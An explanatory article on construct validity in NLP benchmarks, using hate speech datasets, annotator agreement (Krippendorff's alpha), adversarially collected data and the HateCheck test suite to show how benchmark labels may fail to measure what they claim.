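# Construct validity of NLP benchmark datasets: how definitions, annotators and nuisance controls are judged

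## What a labelled text benchmark claims to measure

A labelled text benchmark is a collection of labelled texts and a rule for scoring how closely a program reproduces the labels. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds programs to handle human language, use these benchmarks to compare models and decide which have improved. The labels usually name something people care about outside the dataset, such as hate speech, sexism or gratitude. Construct validity is the degree to which the labels and scores measure the thing named. The term comes from psychological testing, where researchers in the 1950s had to explain what it meant for a test to measure anxiety or intelligence, neither of which anyone can observe directly.

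Many benchmark papers leave it unclear what the benchmark measures. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) describe a benchmark as a task and a metric that stand for some phenomenon. They reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models from leading conferences. About 78% of the articles defined the phenomenon, but nearly half of those definitions were for phenomena with competing meanings or no clear meaning. Only 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured the phenomenon. The sample includes tests of mathematics and programming, so these figures describe a wider field than hate speech research.

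### How people make a benchmark

To build a hate speech benchmark, a team collects posts, perhaps from a social network, and decides whether one item is a sentence, a post or a whole thread. The team writes a codebook that tells annotators how to apply the labels, then recruits annotators, who may be specialists, paid crowdworkers or AI models. Usually several annotators label each post separately. The team checks how often they agree, fixes apparent problems and combines the labels into one per post, often by majority vote. To test a model, someone runs it on the posts and counts how many of its answers match the combined labels.

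For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. They found that choices at every stage affect the labels, and that many of these choices are not reported in the published paper. One interviewee had annotated trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. Because speakers in court interrupt one another, the coders could not tell whether an exchange about a woman's sexual behaviour counted as one reference or three. The team switched to longer passages because it expected the coders to agree more. The labels then no longer recorded how often a claim was repeated, although hearing a claim five times probably affects a listener more than hearing it once.

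### From concept to label

*Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001), a political science paper, distinguishes four levels in measuring a concept. The background concept is all the meanings people attach to a word. The systematised concept is the explicit definition a particular researcher adopts. Indicators are the procedures for scoring cases, and scores are the results. Systematisation is the step from the background concept to the definition, and operationalisation is the step from the definition to a procedure.

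The background concept of hate speech mixes ideas from criminal law, the rules of online platforms and everyday views of bigotry. A team might systematise it as "a message that attacks people for belonging to a protected group". The codebook and the annotators who apply it make up the indicator, and the labels are the scores.

Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought this way of thinking to computer science. They define a construct as an abstraction that researchers cannot observe and must infer from what they can observe, using assumptions. They warn that computer scientists tend to treat a construct and its operationalisation as the same thing. One of their examples is software that American health systems used to find the patients who would gain most from extra care. Its designers used spending on a patient as a proxy for need. But Black patients had cost less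 than white patients with comparable needs, and in one model that researchers examined, Black patients made up only 18% of those selected. Even if the spending figures were accurate, it was a mistake to treat them as a measure of need.

A label recording that annotators marked a post as hateful under a particular codebook is also easily taken to mean that the post is hateful. A benchmark adds a second measurement, because the labels describe texts while the final score describes a model. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measurement to Meaning* that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. A score of 90% directly shows only that the model matched 90% of the labels in that dataset. The claim that the model can detect hate speech goes much further, and it fails if the labels track something else.

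Adcock and Collier argue that validity should be judged against the systematised concept, setting aside disputes about the background concept. On their view, a critic who finds a team's definition of hate speech too narrow is disputing the concept, and the labels may still be a valid measure of what the team defined. Jacobs and Wallach treat such disputes as part of validity, because a contested construct is harder to capture in full, and they ask researchers at least to state which understanding they have chosen. In practice both positions require an explicit definition, because without one a critic cannot tell a bad measure of the intended concept from a good measure of a different one.

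### Where the idea of validity comes from

Psychologists before 1955 often validated a test by correlating it with a criterion, an outcome they accepted as the standard. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, addressed cases where no criterion is good enough. They defined a construct as a postulated attribute of people that test performance is supposed to reflect. They held that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", the set of lawlike relations that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. Researchers validate a test by deriving predictions from this network and checking whether they hold.

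Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an imaginary test X that correlates at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. Someone can use X to predict sweating without deciding what it measures. But if they claim that X measures proneness to anxiety, they have to consider other explanations, such as academic ambition. Cronbach and Meehl therefore add that X correlates at .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at .68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aim. The positive correlations fit anxiety, and the near-zero ones count against ambition. No single correlation settles the matter, and even the whole set supports the anxiety interpretation only to a degree, without proving it.

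Construct validation works only if the network that defines the construct is public. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one psychologist who uses "aggressiveness" for overt assault and another who includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not. The same difficulty arises when people argue over whether a sarcastic post is hate speech.

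*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes what counts as good evidence of validity. It places reliability and validity on one continuum. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible. The matrix shows the correlations among several traits, each measured in several ways. A measure should correlate more strongly with other measures of its own trait than with measures of different traits, even those that share its format.

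A test can fail by correlating too well with tests of other traits. Campbell and Fiske reanalysed a 1936 study of a social intelligence test and a general mental alertness test from the same series. Three parts of the social intelligence test correlated with one another at only .30, .23 and .31. Each part correlated at least as strongly with the mental alertness subtest most like it in format, at .31, .48 and .47. The results gave no reason to think that social intelligence was a separate trait.

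By the 1980s the literature had accumulated so many named types of validity that the psychologist Samuel Messick tried to unify them. *Validity* (Messick, 1987) argues that there is only one type, construct validity, and that it needs several lines of evidence. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) describes it as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores and the actions people base on it. On this account, validity is a property of the interpretation, not the test, so the same labels could support one claim and fail to support another. Messick also used "scores" to cover attributes of objects as well as people, so it is reasonable to apply the theory to texts.

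Messick named two ways a measure can go wrong: construct underrepresentation, where it is too narrow and misses part of the construct, and construct-irrelevant variance, where it is too broad and reliably picks up something else. A measure can have both problems at once. His unified view of validity is widespread, but some disagree with it. Salaudeen and colleagues prefer to keep some kinds of validity, such as content and criterion validity, separate from construct validity. This choice matters little for someone judging a dataset, since a claim about a construct needs more than one kind of support either way.

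### The kinds of evidence

Labelled examples have face validity if they look right to a competent judge. Someone reads a sample of posts with their labels and checks whether any seem absurd. This check is subjective, and Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a first step, since passing it proves little but labels that fail it will probably fail stricter tests too. Eight of the ten researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed made such checks, but none documented or published the results.

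A benchmark has content validity if its definition, codebook and items cover all of the construct and nothing else. A researcher assesses this by comparing the codebook with the definition, and the sample of posts with the range of cases the definition covers. Adcock and Collier ask what an indicator leaves out and what it wrongly includes. They cite Paxton, who noticed that several prominent scholars of democracy included universal suffrage in their definitions but scored countries on male suffrage alone.

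These two are easily confused, in NLP papers as elsewhere. Adcock and Collier refuse to use the label "face validity" because they had found so many definitions of it, and they concede that some readers would apply it to their own questions about content. The suffrage case shows why the two should be kept separate. A list of countries scored on male suffrage might look quite plausible to a reader who checked it country by country, but comparing the scoring rule with the definition reveals the omission. Similarly, a reader can approve every example in a dataset without learning that a whole type of sexism is missing.

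Convergent validity is whether the labels or scores agree with an independent measure of the same construct. That measure could be an external instrument, which researchers built and validated independently of the dataset, such as a psychological scale. Independence is essential. Jacobs and Wallach point out that two scores for the risk of reoffending would probably agree if both counted arrests as crimes, and the agreement would hide their shared fault. NLP datasets are also hard to compare with one another. For example, Harvey and colleagues cite a review of text collections annotated for negation, which found that a third had no annotation guidelines.

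Discriminant validity is whether the labels or scores are distinct from measures of other things. Their correlation with another measure should be about as strong as the true relation between the two constructs, which need not be zero because real constructs overlap. In text datasets, the usual threat is a nuisance feature, a property of the text or its collection that can correlate with the label without being part of the construct, such as a keyword, topic, dialect or length. Examples can also reflect which annotator wrote them. Harvey and colleagues describe work by Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), who could predict the annotator from the examples in some language-understanding benchmarks.

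A dataset has predictive validity if its labels or scores predict outcomes outside the dataset that the construct should predict. If a dataset measures hostility towards women, its labels might predict which messages lead their targets to leave a forum. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish this from the routine machine learning test, in which a model predicts labels for texts it has not seen. Success on that test shows that the labels follow a pattern a model can learn, but the pattern may be unrelated to the construct.

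The literature also uses a few other terms for validity. Criterion validity is agreement with an accepted standard. Adcock and Collier treat it as a special case of convergent evidence, and psychologists call it concurrent validity when the test and the standard come from the same time. Hypothesis validity, or nomological validity, means that the scores fit well-supported theories about the construct. Consequential validity concerns the effects of using the scores, and Messick counted it as part of construct validity rather than a separate type.

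### Reliability and Krippendorff's alpha

Labelling is reliable if repeating it gives the same result. Adcock and Collier link reliability to random error, which scatters repeated measurements, rather than to bias, which pushes them all in one direction. Some methodologists say heavily scattered scores cannot be valid, while others say such scores may still be right on average, but both groups hold that consistency alone does not make scores valid.

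Annotation teams mostly test reliability by comparing annotators with one another. They could also ask the same annotator to label the same text again later, but Harvey and colleagues report a finding that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main NLP archive did so. A common measure of agreement between annotators is Krippendorff's alpha, which Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines as

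α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the disagreement observed among the labels and Dₑ is the disagreement to expect if chance had assigned them. Perfect agreement makes Dₒ zero and alpha 1. Agreement at the level of chance makes the two equal and alpha 0. For two annotators and a yes-or-no label with no gaps in the data, the formula reduces to

α = 1 − (n − 1) × d / (n₀ × n₁)

where d is the number of items on which they differ, n is the total number of labels (two per item), and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of "no" and "yes" labels. In Krippendorff's own example two people judge ten items and differ on four. Between them they give 14 noes and 6 yeses, so alpha is 1 − (19 × 4) / (14 × 6), or about 0.095. They agree on 60% of the items, yet people who mostly answer "no" would agree nearly that often by luck.

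Alpha compares annotators only with each other. In *intercoder agreement with atlas.ti*, a note on software for coding texts, Krippendorff ranks this evidence below a comparison with a trusted standard. He still recommends it because such standards are rarely available, and if one covered every item, there would be little reason to code the items again.

### One hundred posts

Annotators can agree with each other even when their labels don't measure what the dataset claims to measure. In an invented dataset of 100 posts, 20 are hateful and 20 contain a slur, with 10 posts in both groups. The hateful posts without a slur might describe a minority as vermin in polite language, and the harmless posts with one might quote an insult to condemn it. Two annotators, working separately, label every post with a slur as hate and every other post as not hate, so they agree on all 100 posts but mislabel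 20.

| Number of posts | Hateful? | Contains a slur? | Label from both annotators | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Yes | Yes | Hate | Yes |
| 10 | Yes | No | Not hate | No |
| 10 | No | Yes | Hate | No |
| 70 | No | No | Not hate | Yes |

The annotators always agree, so d is 0 and alpha is 1, but half of their hate labels are wrong and they have missed half of the hate. The shortcut is realistic, since some of the researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed had seen annotators judge a text's sentiment by its keywords instead of reading it carefully.

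Suppose two annotators instead read every post, and each misses three hateful posts and wrongly flags three harmless ones, with no mistakes in common. They differ on 12 posts, and alpha drops to about 0.63. Yet each labels 94 posts correctly, compared with 80 for the annotators who went by slurs, and 17 of each one's 20 hate labels are correct. Each mistake also produces a disagreement that a third person can settle, whereas the annotators who went by slurs produce no disagreements to review.

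The slur-based labels have both of Messick's faults, since they leave out hate without slurs and include slurs without hate. A quick check of face validity could easily miss the omission, because only 10 of the 80 posts labelled "not hate" are hateful, so a random sample of ten would contain one or two. A discriminant check would do better, because across the 100 posts the true correlation between hatefulness and slurs is 0.375, while the correlation between the labels and slurs is 1. But calculating the true correlation requires someone to judge hatefulness without using the slur rule.

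The fault also distorts the score of any model tested against the labels. A filter that flags every slur would match all 100 labels. A model that recognised hate perfectly would match 80, and only half of the posts it flagged would count as correct. Anyone using this benchmark to choose between the two would pick the filter.

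## The dataset builders' standard: a definition, trained annotators and hard examples

The slur filter scores well on the invented dataset because the annotators also relied on slurs, and nobody had looked for posts where that rule fails. Dataset builders try to prevent this by writing a definition, training annotators to apply it, and adding texts that a keyword rule would mislabel. They consider a benchmark sound once trained annotators agree on the labels of such texts.

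This standard has a lot in its favour. A written definition gives critics something to check the labels against. Agreement among trained annotators suggests that people other than the definition's author can apply it. Hard examples block shortcuts to a high score, so a model that still does well has probably learned something close to the construct. The standard is also practical, because a team can meet it with its own staff and texts. Checking labels against an outside measure of hate would be harder because, as Krippendorff notes, trusted standards are rarely available.

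### Bowman and Dahl's criteria

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) give a general version of this standard. At the time, models were matching or beating human scores on popular benchmarks while failing simple tests of the same skills. The paper's four criteria are meant for benchmarks of general language understanding, such as answering questions about a passage, but they also apply to hate speech benchmarks.

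The first criterion is validity, which means that a model that does well on the benchmark should do well on the task throughout the domain. The test texts should reflect the full range of language in that domain and test every behaviour the task requires. They should also contain so few accidental clues that no system can approach human performance without showing those behaviours. The second criterion is reliable annotation. Labels can be unreliable because annotators are careless, because guidelines are vague, or because reasonable people read a text differently. When reasonable people disagree, Bowman and Dahl would let builders discard the text or record the spread of answers.

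The third criterion is statistical power, the ability to detect a real difference between two models. A few thousand examples are typically enough to tell 80% accuracy from 81%, but telling 98% from 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. The fourth is that a benchmark should favour a model without harmful social biases over an otherwise equal model that has them. Bowman and Dahl suggest adding separate test sets, built by experts, that each measure one type of bias.

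They believed that no benchmark for a difficult, broad task met all four criteria. They also knew of no simple test for the first criterion, so under this standard the evidence for validity comes mainly from how a team built its dataset.

### A hate speech dataset built to this standard

Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, describe a dataset of 41,255 short English texts, 54% of them hateful. They took their definition from a 2012 paper by Warner and Hirschberg: "abusive speech targeting specific group characteristics", with ethnic origin, religion, gender and sexual orientation as examples. They then divided hate into five types:

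- Derogation, meaning explicit attacks or insults (9,907 texts)
- Animosity, meaning implicit or subtle abuse (3,439)
- Dehumanisation, such as describing people as insects or rats (906)
- Threatening language, which includes encouraging others to do harm (606)
- Support for hateful entities, such as praise for a hateful organisation or event (207)

Another 7,197 hateful texts, all from the first round, have no type label. Coverage of the types is also uneven, so a test set made from a tenth of the data would hold only about 20 texts of the last type.

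To count as hate, a text must target a vulnerable, marginalised or discriminated-against group. Annotators received a list of 29 identities to focus on, but could go beyond it. Men, white people and heterosexuals were out of scope, so a text attacking men for being men counts as "not hate", even though the borrowed definition mentions gender. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) reports that the codebook also treats hate as intentional, though it says intent can be hard to infer.

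Two experts in online hate supervised twenty annotators. Ten worked for twelve weeks and ten joined for the last four. Each had a half-day of training, at least one individual session and a daily meeting, and could message the experts with questions while working. All the annotators had seen other people abused online, and 55% had been targets themselves. The team revised the guidelines after each round, when annotators had asked for more detail.

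### Four rounds of fooling a model

The annotators wrote the texts themselves on a web platform, where they tried to make a hate speech classifier give the wrong answer and saw its response immediately. After each round, the team trained a new classifier on the accumulated data, and the annotators tried to fool that one. The first classifier had been trained on 11 older datasets, with 468,928 texts in total.

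In round 1 the annotators relied on their own ingenuity. For round 2 the team gave them 22 prompts from earlier research on where classifiers fail, such as rhetorical questions, misspelt slurs and harmless swearing. In round 3 the annotators looked for real hateful content online and altered it substantially before entering it. Round 4 was the same, except that each annotator also had a target group to study.

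Half the texts in rounds 2, 3 and 4 belong to contrast sets, in which an annotator changes an existing text just enough to flip its correct label. An annotator might replace "black people" with "the local council", or negate an attack. The two versions share most of their words, which should make those words less useful as clues to the label, although whether this removes keyword effects needs testing. Annotators made these edits without seeing the classifier's response. In 18 cases the edit failed to flip the label, and the team found the mistake too late to correct it.

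| Round | Source of the texts | Texts | Share that fooled the model | Alpha | Texts sent to experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Annotators' invention | 11,157 | 54.7% | Not reported | 1,011 |
| 2 | Known weaknesses, plus contrast sets | 9,996 | 34.3% | 0.815 | 760 |
| 3 | Adapted real content, plus contrast sets | 9,950 | 27.8% | 0.55 | 981 |
| 4 | Adapted real content by target group, plus contrast sets | 10,152 | 27.7% | 0.52 | 967 |

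In round 1, another annotator checked the label on each text, and the experts discarded 385 of the 1,011 texts sent to them. From round 2 onwards, three to five other annotators checked each original text that had fooled the classifier, and one checked each contrast text. An original text went to an expert if at least two checkers objected, and a contrast text went to an expert if its one checker objected.

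In round 2, Vidgen and colleagues found a problem that would not have been visible in the finished dataset. Some annotators had been using a template, repeating a sentence such as "[group] are [insult]" and changing only the group. They did this partly to cover many groups and partly to exploit a weakness they had found. A classifier easily learns such a pattern, so the team banned templates.

They also found that the classifier scored well on unseen texts by annotators whose work was in the training data, but substantially worse when they held some annotators out of training. It had apparently learned individual annotators' writing habits, an effect Geva and colleagues had found in other benchmarks. From then on, about half of each test set came from annotators who did not appear in the training data.

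The other half still comes from familiar writers, and the contrast sets create another leak. Paschalides and colleagues found that the official split can put an original text and its edited version in different sets, one in training and the other in test. They removed 14.7% of the training texts to keep such groups together.

### Whether fooling a model makes better data

Bowman and Dahl share the builders' aims but reject this method. They criticize DynaBench, a project that Vidgen and Kiela, two of the dataset's builders, also worked on. A benchmark that contains only texts model A gets wrong omits anything A already does well, even if it is essential to the task. Model B can then rank first by making different mistakes from A, because the benchmark lacks the texts that would reveal B's mistakes. Bowman and Dahl prefer to start with ordinary crowdsourced texts and have experts add contrast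 sets to fill the gaps.

This objection only partly applies to the hate speech dataset, because the team kept texts that failed to fool the classifier, which made up nearly three-quarters of the total in round 4. The team also used contrast sets, much as Bowman and Dahl recommend. But Bowman and Dahl also want a benchmark to reflect the full range of language in its domain, which is harder to achieve with texts that annotators wrote for the dataset. The dataset contains no sample of what people post, so it cannot be used to measure how often a classifier errs on a real platform.

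Experiments on other tasks give another reason for caution. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned workers to write questions with or without a model to fool. Models trained on the questions written to fool a model usually did better on other datasets built that way, but worse on a varied collection of other tests. *Beat the AI* (2020) reports that the stronger the model people had to fool, the less their questions resembled ordinary ones.

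*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) starts from the hypothesis that many rounds overcome this limitation. In its experiments, people fooled a fixed model at a roughly constant rate, but the rate fell when the researchers kept updating the model. The drop in the success rate in the hate speech project, from 54.7% to 27.7%, therefore probably reflects better classifiers, especially since the annotators were gaining experience.

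The evidence for the later rounds is more mixed. On the round 4 test set, the last classifier used in the project reached a macro-F1 of about 76 out of 100, compared with about 75 for a classifier trained on round 2 alone. (Macro-F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and gives the hateful and harmless classes equal weight.) Much of the benefit may have come from round 2, when the team introduced the list of known weaknesses and the contrast sets.

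### What the agreement figures measure

An alpha of 0.815 is high for hate speech, and Vidgen and colleagues describe it as extremely high agreement. However, the checkers saw each label before they judged it. They marked the label correct or incorrect, or flagged the text as unrealistic or as having the wrong type or target. The calculation counts flags as "incorrect" and covers only the original texts, not the contrast sets.

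The paper does not say whether alpha was calculated on the checkers' verdicts or on the hate labels those verdicts imply, and the choice can greatly change the result. Suppose two careless checkers see the same 100 texts, half of them labelled as hate. Without reading, each accepts 95 labels and rejects five at random. They happen to reject different ones, five labelled as hate and five not, so they differ on ten texts. Alpha on the implied labels is 1 − (199 × 10) / (100 × 100), or about 0.80, nearly the figure for round 2. Alpha on the verdicts, of which 190 are "correct" and 10 "incorrect", is about −0.05. An alpha of 0.815 would be impressive on verdicts, since the checkers would have to reject the same texts, but on implied labels it could come largely from a habit of accepting.

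The project's checkers were not this careless, since they sent hundreds of texts to the experts in every round. But even attentive people tend to favour an answer they have already seen. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) report a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators on subjective tasks, some of whom saw labels suggested by a language model. Those annotators adopted the suggestions so often that the distribution of labels changed significantly. They worked no faster but felt more confident. In the hate speech project, the suggestions came from a trained colleague, who might well carry more authority than a language model.

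Ding, Botzer and Weninger (2021), in *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth*, found very high acceptance rates in a more factual task, linking names in a text to Wikipedia pages. Workers accepted 18,274 of the 18,301 links that one program made in one dataset. The same program scored much lower against labels that people had produced from scratch, partly because the usual scoring requires an exact match.

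Seeing a label first does not necessarily make annotation worse. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) recounts a 1993 experiment in which people who corrected a program's part-of-speech tags agreed with one another more than people who tagged from scratch. Their tags were also closer to an independent annotation. In the hate speech dataset, the first label also has some authority because the writer of a text knows what it was meant to convey. Still, the 0.815 shows that colleagues found the labels acceptable, not that they would have chosen the same ones unprompted.

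Agreement also fell sharply, to 0.55 in round 3 and 0.52 in round 4, when the annotators turned to real material. Vidgen and colleagues point out that these rounds contain more animosity, which people tend to disagree about, and that 0.55 is comparable with other hate speech datasets. Animosity rose from 15% of hateful texts in round 2 to 24% in round 3, but this increase probably explains only part of the fall. The lower figures are more relevant to how well the definition works on the language of real forums.

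### HateCheck and the rise from 60% to 95%

The strongest result in the dataset's favour comes from HateCheck, a separate functional test suite of short cases that each check one specific behaviour of a classifier. The classifier that the annotators faced in round 1 got 60% of the cases right. The one they faced in round 4, trained on the older datasets and the first three rounds, got 95%. It also did about equally well on hateful and harmless cases, whereas the round 2 classifier got 91% of the hateful cases right but only 67% of the harmless ones.

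*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) began with a list of 59 behaviours worth testing, drawn from earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems remove posts in which people quote hate to object to it. The researchers kept 29 behaviours for which they could write cases with a clear label, and dropped humour because people disagree about when a joke is hateful.

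Eighteen of the 29 tests cover ways of expressing hate, such as threats, slurs, rhetorical questions and odd spellings. The other 11 cover harmless texts that resemble hate, such as reclaimed slurs, insults aimed at objects, and sentences like "No Muslim deserves to die". The researchers made most cases by filling templates with each of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Templates let a tester change the group and hold everything else constant, which makes them suitable here even though they had been a fault in the training data.

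Ten trained annotators then labelled the cases independently, five to each case. Their agreement was 0.93 on Fleiss' kappa, another measure that corrects for chance. Independent labelling gives better evidence than asking annotators to accept or reject a label they are shown, but the researchers had already chosen behaviours with clear answers. They also removed 22 cases on which fewer than four of the five annotators agreed with the intended label, along with every other case from the same templates, which left 3,728 cases.

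HateCheck exposed serious faults in the classifiers of the time. In December 2020 Perspective, Google's widely used moderation tool, correctly classified 89.5% of the hateful cases but only 48.2% of the harmless ones. It correctly classified 3.8% of the negated statements, which suggests that it detected the hateful phrase but did not account for the "no" in front of it.

However, HateCheck is only a partly independent check on the dataset. Two of the dataset's four authors, Vidgen and Waseem, are among HateCheck's six. Röttger and his co-authors wrote the test cases between 23 November and 13 December 2020, during work on the dataset. The round 2 prompts overlap heavily with the tests. Both include counter-speech, negation, harmless swearing, abuse of objects, and slurs with spaces between letters. All seven of HateCheck's groups are among the dataset's ten most common targets.

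Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge the risk. They found no exact matches between the two sets, and only 21 after ignoring capitals and punctuation, so copied sentences cannot explain the improvement. The shared list of weaknesses might explain it, because the annotators had practised writing the kinds of text that HateCheck contains and the classifier had trained on what they wrote.

Results from Paschalides and colleagues (2026) fit this explanation. They trained a small classifier on each of three hate speech datasets and tested it on the others and on HateCheck. Training on this dataset gave a macro-F1 of 0.845 on HateCheck, compared with 0.273 and 0.334 after training on two collections of social media posts. This was the only case in which training on one dataset transferred well to another, and both datasets were written to probe classifiers. The rise to 95% is therefore good evidence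 that the later classifiers had overcome a known set of weaknesses, but weaker evidence that they recognise hate wherever it occurs. Both teams caution that a good result on HateCheck shows only the absence of particular faults.

### Use in 2026

Researchers still use both resources to rank models. Paschalides and colleagues tested GPT-6 Sol, a commercial model from OpenAI, without training it for the task. It scored 0.897 on the dataset and 0.976 on HateCheck. They could not rule out that the models had seen the texts during training, a real possibility because the data has been public for years. The cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.974 on HateCheck, a difference of only a handful of cases, so HateCheck is also starting to lack the statistical power to distinguish between such models.

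The two resources also influence choices indirectly. *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) uses OpenAI's moderation tool to detect hate because of the tool's results on HateModerate, a benchmark assembled from several datasets, including these two. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) adapted HateCheck's design to ten other languages, leaving out reclaimed slurs and slurs with a second, innocent meaning because most of those languages have no direct equivalent. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) extends the approach to languages of Southeast Asia, including Indonesian and Tamil. The dataset's main claim to quality is agreement between annotators. Papers still supply this kind of validity evidence in full more often than any other, in 11 of the 17 audited in *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

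HateCheck can still reveal faults that don't show in its overall score. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four language models, all of which scored above 0.95 when hateful and harmless cases were weighted equally. They also compared the models' results on identical sentences that differed only in the group named. Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. One classifier in the original HateCheck study similarly misjudged cases about women roughly twice as often as cases about other groups.

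## The measurement theorists' standard: several kinds of evidence for one claim

Most of the evidence for the hate speech dataset comes from the people who built it. They trained the annotators and settled the disputes, and two of them helped write HateCheck. Measurement theorists, who bring methods from psychology and political science to AI, think evidence from such closely connected sources is too weak to support a claim about hate. They treat a benchmark as a measuring instrument, like an anxiety scale, and expect the argument for its validity to draw on several kinds of evidence with different weaknesses.

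Several kinds of evidence are needed to rule out rival explanations of what labels measure. If labels measure hate, they should look right to a competent reader, cover every type of hate in the definition, agree with other measures of hate, differ from measures of mere rudeness, and predict some of the harm that hate does. Labels that only track slurs could look right in a small sample, and only the other checks would reveal the problem. Jacobs and Wallach therefore treat construct validity as a matter of degree and hold that people have to support claims about it with critical reasoning.

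### Seven checks on one measure

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, work through an example close to hate speech, in which an imagined team wants to know how much of a chatbot's output demeans social groups. The team first chooses the groups, such as women, people over 40 and disabled people. It then searches fields such as social psychology and sociolinguistics for patterns of demeaning wording, like comparing a group to animals or to a disease, and decides to count how often each pattern occurs. It chooses annotators and writes their guidelines only after that. Settling the definition first lets outsiders challenge it, because they can object to a list of patterns without knowing how to run an annotation project.

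The team then checks the measure in several ways. A colleague reviewing the list may notice that it omits common slurs, a problem of face validity. Disabled people may add that it omits the habit of calling them "inspirational", a problem of content validity. For convergent validity, the team compares its counts with those of a program trained to find the same patterns. Because both use the same definition, a large difference points to a fault in one of the procedures. For discriminant validity, the team compares its counts with measures of hostility and negative sentiment, which should overlap with demeaning text but not match it.

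Hypothesis validity and predictive validity concern how the measure relates to other facts. If demeaning text is a common source of user complaints, high counts should coincide with complaints. Chatbots also tend to demean a group when the user has mentioned it, so the counts should predict which requests named one of the groups. A program that only counted the names of groups would probably predict this too, so the result is weak evidence unless the team also checks neutral text about the same groups. Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the counts. A company that suppresses text with high counts may block a disabled person who wants help writing about their own life.

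### Evidence for which claim?

A measure can pass many checks and still mislead if people claim too much for it. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore treat validity as a property of claims rather than datasets. They quote Cronbach and Meehl: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

Their main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A high score might support the claim that a model can answer other questions of this kind, but this requires evidence that the questions cover the three subjects and that the result holds in other settings. The claim that a model can answer scientific questions in general also requires evidence linking GPQA scores to another measure, such as real graduate exams. The claim that it can reason in general needs the most evidence, because reasoning is a construct. GPQA scores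 would have to agree with scores on other tests of reasoning and differ from scores on tests of memory. Salaudeen and colleagues find that the paper introducing GPQA established neither.

Some claims about hate speech models also go further than matching a dataset's labels but not as far as recognising hate. One example is the claim that a model would agree with the moderators of a particular forum, which researchers can test directly by comparing the two on posts from that forum. The claim that the model recognises hate concerns a construct, so it needs the full range of evidence.

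Salaudeen and colleagues require different evidence for different claims, whereas Wallach and colleagues recommend all seven kinds of evidence for any measure of an abstract concept. The more flexible approach draws on the psychometricians Lissitz and Samuelsen, who argued in 2007 that a test can be valid for a practical use if it reliably predicts something useful, even if nobody agrees on what it measures. A forum owner might be content with a classifier that predicts moderators' decisions. But nobody can then say when the predictions will fail, for instance after users invent new insults.

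Salaudeen and colleagues want claims about constructs to rest on an explicit nomological network, the web of expected relations that Cronbach and Meehl described, and they note that AI research has none. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) uses a network from the theory of human intelligence. Under this proposal, a model's reasoning score would combine its results on the tasks that the theory connects to reasoning, and researchers would check whether the score rises and falls with related abilities such as working memory. If it does not, either the benchmarks are poor or the theory does not fit machines. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that a division of human intelligence into separate abilities may not carry over to AI. This problem is smaller for hate speech labels, because people write the texts and social scientists already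 study how people express hatred.

### A worksheet for benchmark builders

Liu, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *ECBD*, turn the standard into a worksheet of 20 questions. The title stands for evidence-centred benchmark design, a method they adapted from educational testing. Two questions ask which models or people the benchmark will test and how its users should interpret the results. The other 18 cover five parts of the design:

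- Capability: what the benchmark should measure
- Content: the pool of test items
- Adaptation: how to prompt or train a model for the test
- Assembly: which items from the pool to use
- Evidence: how to score each answer and combine the scores

For every part, builders describe what they did, justify it, and support the justification with evidence. A hate speech team could describe its test texts as adapted forum posts, justify them as realistic, and support this by asking forum moderators whether the adapted posts resemble the ones they see.

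Liu and colleagues filled in the worksheet for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and for SuperGLUE and HELM, two larger benchmarks that reuse existing datasets. The builders of all three described their choices more often than they justified them, and rarely gathered evidence of validity. For example, HELM's creators used BoolQ to measure social bias without explaining why questions collected for another purpose would reveal it. One of HELM's measures of racial bias counts words such as "gomez" and "martinez" in a model's output and compares the groups' totals with equal shares, but HELM's creators did not explain why equal shares are the right comparison. Liu and colleagues relied only on the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so they may have missed evidence that the builders published elsewhere.

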